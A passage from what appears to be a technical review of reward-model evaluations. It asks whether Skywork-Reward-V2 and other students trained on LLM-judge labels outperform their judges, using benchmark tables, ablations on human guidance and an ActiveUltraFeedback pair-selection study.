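For the comparison, Liu and colleagues combined all the models they had used for labelling into one aggregated judge. This ensemble ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to newer models with reasoning and web search. Both reward models in this table are based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

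| Test | Ensemble | Standard 8B | Experimental 8B | Standard model's lead | Experimental model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.9 | 96.4 | 97.8 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| PPE, human votes | 75.7 | 77.3 | 79.8 | +1.6 | +4.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 89.6 | 83.4 | 87.2 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RMB | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.3 | +3.8 | +6.7 |
| RM-Bench | 89.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 | +3.8 | +7.0 |
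| JudgeBench | 87.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 | −7.8 | −4.4 |
| Average | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.6 | −0.2 | +2.6 |

On average, the standard model is about level with the ensemble, and the experimental model is ahead. Both score below the ensemble on the two tests made up entirely of hard problems with checkable answers. This makes sense because the ensemble can work through a problem before it answers, while a reward model must score a response in a single pass.

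An ensemble is much harder to beat than the usual single judge. The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 70.9, slightly above GPT-4o's 70.4 but 15 points below the ensemble. Voting alone can hardly explain such a large gap, since LMArena's panel beat its best member by less than a point on human votes. Most of the gap probably comes from the newer and stronger judges in the ensemble.

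Liu and colleagues give no results for most of the ensemble's individual judges, so the best of them might outperform the ensemble, as happened on one of Kohli's datasets. They also sampled expensive judges like o3 fewer times, because repeated calls cost too much. If they combined votes as they did for labelling, first within each judge and then across judges, the smaller sample made o3's verdict noisier but didn't reduce its weight. More calls would probably help most on correctness, where the ensemble already leads.

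The ensemble may also differ from the judges that produced the training labels because those judges saw similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts. The description of the benchmark test doesn't mention any such examples. If the ensemble had none, the test understates the quality of the labeller that the student learned from.

### Why the JudgeBench gap is uncertain

On JudgeBench, Liu and colleagues report an unweighted average of four subjects, although their percentages correspond to very different numbers of pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, which isn't on their list of labelling judges, beats the experimental reward model by 86.2% to 83.4% on this average. Counting every pair equally reverses the ranking, with the reward model right on 286 of the 350 pairs and o3-mini on 283.

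The reversal happens because the reward model is much better on knowledge (79.9% against 67.5%), the largest subject, and worse on reasoning and coding. There is no such breakdown for the ensemble, so its 4.4-point lead over the experimental model on JudgeBench could be larger or smaller if every pair counted equally. This problem doesn't affect its lead on PPE's correctness test.

### How far to trust the leads on the other tests

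PPE has enough human votes that leads of 1.6 and 4.1 points are not luck. But those votes come from Chatbot Arena, and the first stage used all the originally human-labelled pairs in the collection, very likely including the public Arena votes on which Liu and colleagues had trained the student described above. The reward models could learn Arena voters' preferences from such data, while the ensemble had to predict them without it.

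RMB is less useful as evidence about human preferences because its labels come from GPT-4's ratings, with people checking their quality. A reward model may lead on RMB partly because it is better at predicting GPT-4's ratings.

Another reason for caution is that the leads over the ensemble come from only a few base models. Of the eight released models, only the two based on Llama-3.1-8B beat the ensemble on any test. The one based on Qwen3-8B is almost the same size and learned from the same 26 million pairs, but it averages 79.3, 6.5 points below its Llama counterpart and 6.7 below the ensemble. However, in an additional experiment, a student based on Gemma-2-9B reached 82.8 and also beat the ensemble, on three tests.

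Land and Bikel found unusually high agreement with wrong benchmark labels in this same model family, which could inflate a score by more than the standard model's 0.9-point lead on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and a later search for shorter overlaps found no real contamination. Such searches can miss paraphrased test items, and they can't show whether developers made choices based on benchmark scores. The large difference between the Llama and Qwen students remains unexplained.

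### What the human guidance contributed

If the reward models' success came mainly from the judges' labels, the method should also work without people. Liu and colleagues found that in the first round, filtering new data with the judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over using the judges without those examples.

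They then ran all eight rounds of the first stage with and without human guidance, on an early version of the data. The version without guidance used the judges and the best reward model as filters, but the judges saw no human-labelled examples. The scores are averages over six tests, leaving out RewardBench 2:

| Training data | Seed data | After round 1 | After round 4 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
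| No filtering | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

By the end, the judges' unguided filtering raised the score about 2 points over no filtering, and human guidance added nearly 5 more. Guidance mattered even more for the reversed pairs. Adding them raised the score by 2 to 5 points at every stage with guidance but lowered it at seven of the nine stages without it, presumably because too many of the discarded labels had been right.

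Unlike the standard 8B model, the experimental one beats the ensemble on average. The difference between them is the reversed pairs, which in this experiment helped only when people had guided the filtering. The experimental model's lead over its judges is therefore hard to attribute to distillation.

The version without guidance is the closest example here to a student trained only on judge labels, though its public datasets came with their own labels. On the same six tests, the full ensemble averages 86.4, about 12 points higher. This comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because it contains newer judges than the early rounds used and the experiment stopped before the second stage. Two of the early judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average 71.4 and 71.8, so the student beat each by about 3 points. Most of this lead isn't due to their labels, since the seed data had already brought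 the student to 71.0.

### How human the human labels were

People working without tools contributed little. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and varied how much help annotators got. Labels based only on the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, which is within the differences between the sets of pairs used for each condition. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had machine-written notes about each pair, such as what a good response should contain. Adding search engines, code execution and strong language models to the notes increased the gain to 3.2 points.

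The agreement rates with the gold labels show a similar pattern. "Objective" pairs here are those with a fairly clear right answer:

| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Judges with human curation and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures favour labellers that work like the annotators who made the gold labels, and those annotators had help from language models. Even so, the difference between 75% and 93% is large enough that it matters which judge the student surpassed. A judge that sees the right examples makes less than a third as many errors on objective pairs as one that doesn't. If the errors were random, this would cut the number of labels needed to about a third.

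The human contribution thus combines people's own judgment, facts they looked up, programs they ran and the opinions of other models. Calling all of it human supervision is reasonable, since people made the final decisions, but it's a different kind of outside information from the plain votes in Chatbot Arena.

People also checked the second stage's filter by labelling a sample of its decisions. They agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. Most of the filter's accuracy came from the gold reward model, which was trained only on human labels and reached 84% and 88% by itself. The best reward model from the first stage reached 78% and 79%.

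### The internal test of human agreement

Because models helped to create many benchmark labels, Liu and colleagues also measured agreement with people on an internal set of pairs held out from training. The standard 8B model agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4B Qwen student narrowly beat both judges with 75.6%, and the 1.7B student fell short of both with 71.0%.

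The reward model beat GPT-4o by 6.9 points, but this test didn't include the ensemble, which beat GPT-4o by 8.0 points on PPE's human votes. If the ensemble did as well here, it would be slightly ahead of the reward model. The size of the test isn't reported, so we can't tell how much of the reward model's lead over GPT-4o could be chance.

The internal test's labels may also favor the reward model. If the annotators who labelled that test followed the same guidelines as those who made the gold labels, the reward model had been trained toward their standards. The single judges might have done better with those guidelines and a few labelled examples in the prompt. Testing this would have been easy and would have given a fairer comparison with the judges that labelled the data.

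### The same judge with different pairs

A student can also do well or badly because of which pairs the judge was asked to label. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, isolated this effect. They had 30 language models respond to the prompts from UltraFeedback and compared ways of choosing two responses per prompt for labelling. The judge always scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won. They trained the same base model on each resulting dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2:

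| How the pair was chosen | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Two responses predicted to be among the best | 51.4% |
| Two random responses | 56.8% |
| Best and worst after the judge scored all 30 | 60.8% |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 62.9% |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model, large one wins | 39.0% |

With the same judge and prompts, the choice of pairs changed the student's accuracy by up to 11.5 points, far more than the roughly 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues consider meaningful on this test. The first method finds excellent responses but gives the judge pairs of similar quality, which it is more likely to mislabel. The fourth method uses an auxiliary reward model, trained on the judge's labels as they come in, to look for pairs in which one response might be much better than the other.

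The last row shows that a wide gap in quality between paired responses isn't enough. This method needs no judge because it assumes a 32-billion-parameter model's response is better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. That assumption should nearly always be right, but the student did far worse than one trained on judged random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since all the responses come from the same two models.

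Choosing pairs well is one of the few ways to improve a student without outside information, because the auxiliary reward model learns only from the judge. But it doesn't replace better labels. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts from an earlier Skywork preference dataset, a reward model trained on the dataset's original pairs and labels was still better than any of theirs.

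These experiments compare students with each other, not with the judge, so they don't establish whether any student surpassed it. They do affect how to read the other results, where a student's lead or deficit against its judge may partly reflect how well the developer chose the training pairs.

### The claims side by side

This table applies the fair comparison to the main published claims, including three from earlier sections. The lead is the reward model's score minus the judge's, in percentage points:

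| Reward model | Judge | Other supervision | Test | Lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | GPT-4 | Known answers for 57% of pairs | MT-Bench, human-labelled | +9.0 | Probably ahead, but not through distillation alone |
| Eurus-RM-7B | GPT-4 | As above | AutoJ, human-labelled | +2.6 | Unclear, as the scoring of ties could explain it |
| Starling-RM-34B | GPT-4 | None apparent | AutoJ, human-labelled | +0.7 | No clear lead |
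| Starling-RM-34B | GPT-4 | None apparent | MT-Bench, human-labelled | −3.5 | Behind |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, standard 8B | Ensemble of its judges | Human labels, existing public labels | Average of seven tests | −0.2 | Level |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental 8B | Ensemble of its judges | As above | PPE, human votes | +4.1 | Ahead, with human supervision |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental 8B | Ensemble of its judges | As above | PPE, correctness, verifiable | −2.4 | Behind |
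| Skywork-Reward-V2, standard 8B | GPT-4o, one of its judges | As above | Internal, human-labelled | +6.9 | Ahead of one judge, ensemble untested |
| Zhang and colleagues' 7B process reward model | Qwen2.5-72B, majority of eight | Known final answers | ProcessBench, located errors | +12.3 | Ahead, with outside information |
| Zhou and colleagues' 3B student, unlabelled setting | GPT-4o, scores without reasoning | None | RewardBench reasoning, verifiable | +12.3 | Ahead of a judge used below its best |
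| Gadetsky and colleagues' 14B process reward model | Same base model, marks only | A mild assumption about where mistakes fall | ProcessBench, located errors | +11.2 | Ahead of this judge, behind the same model writing a critique |
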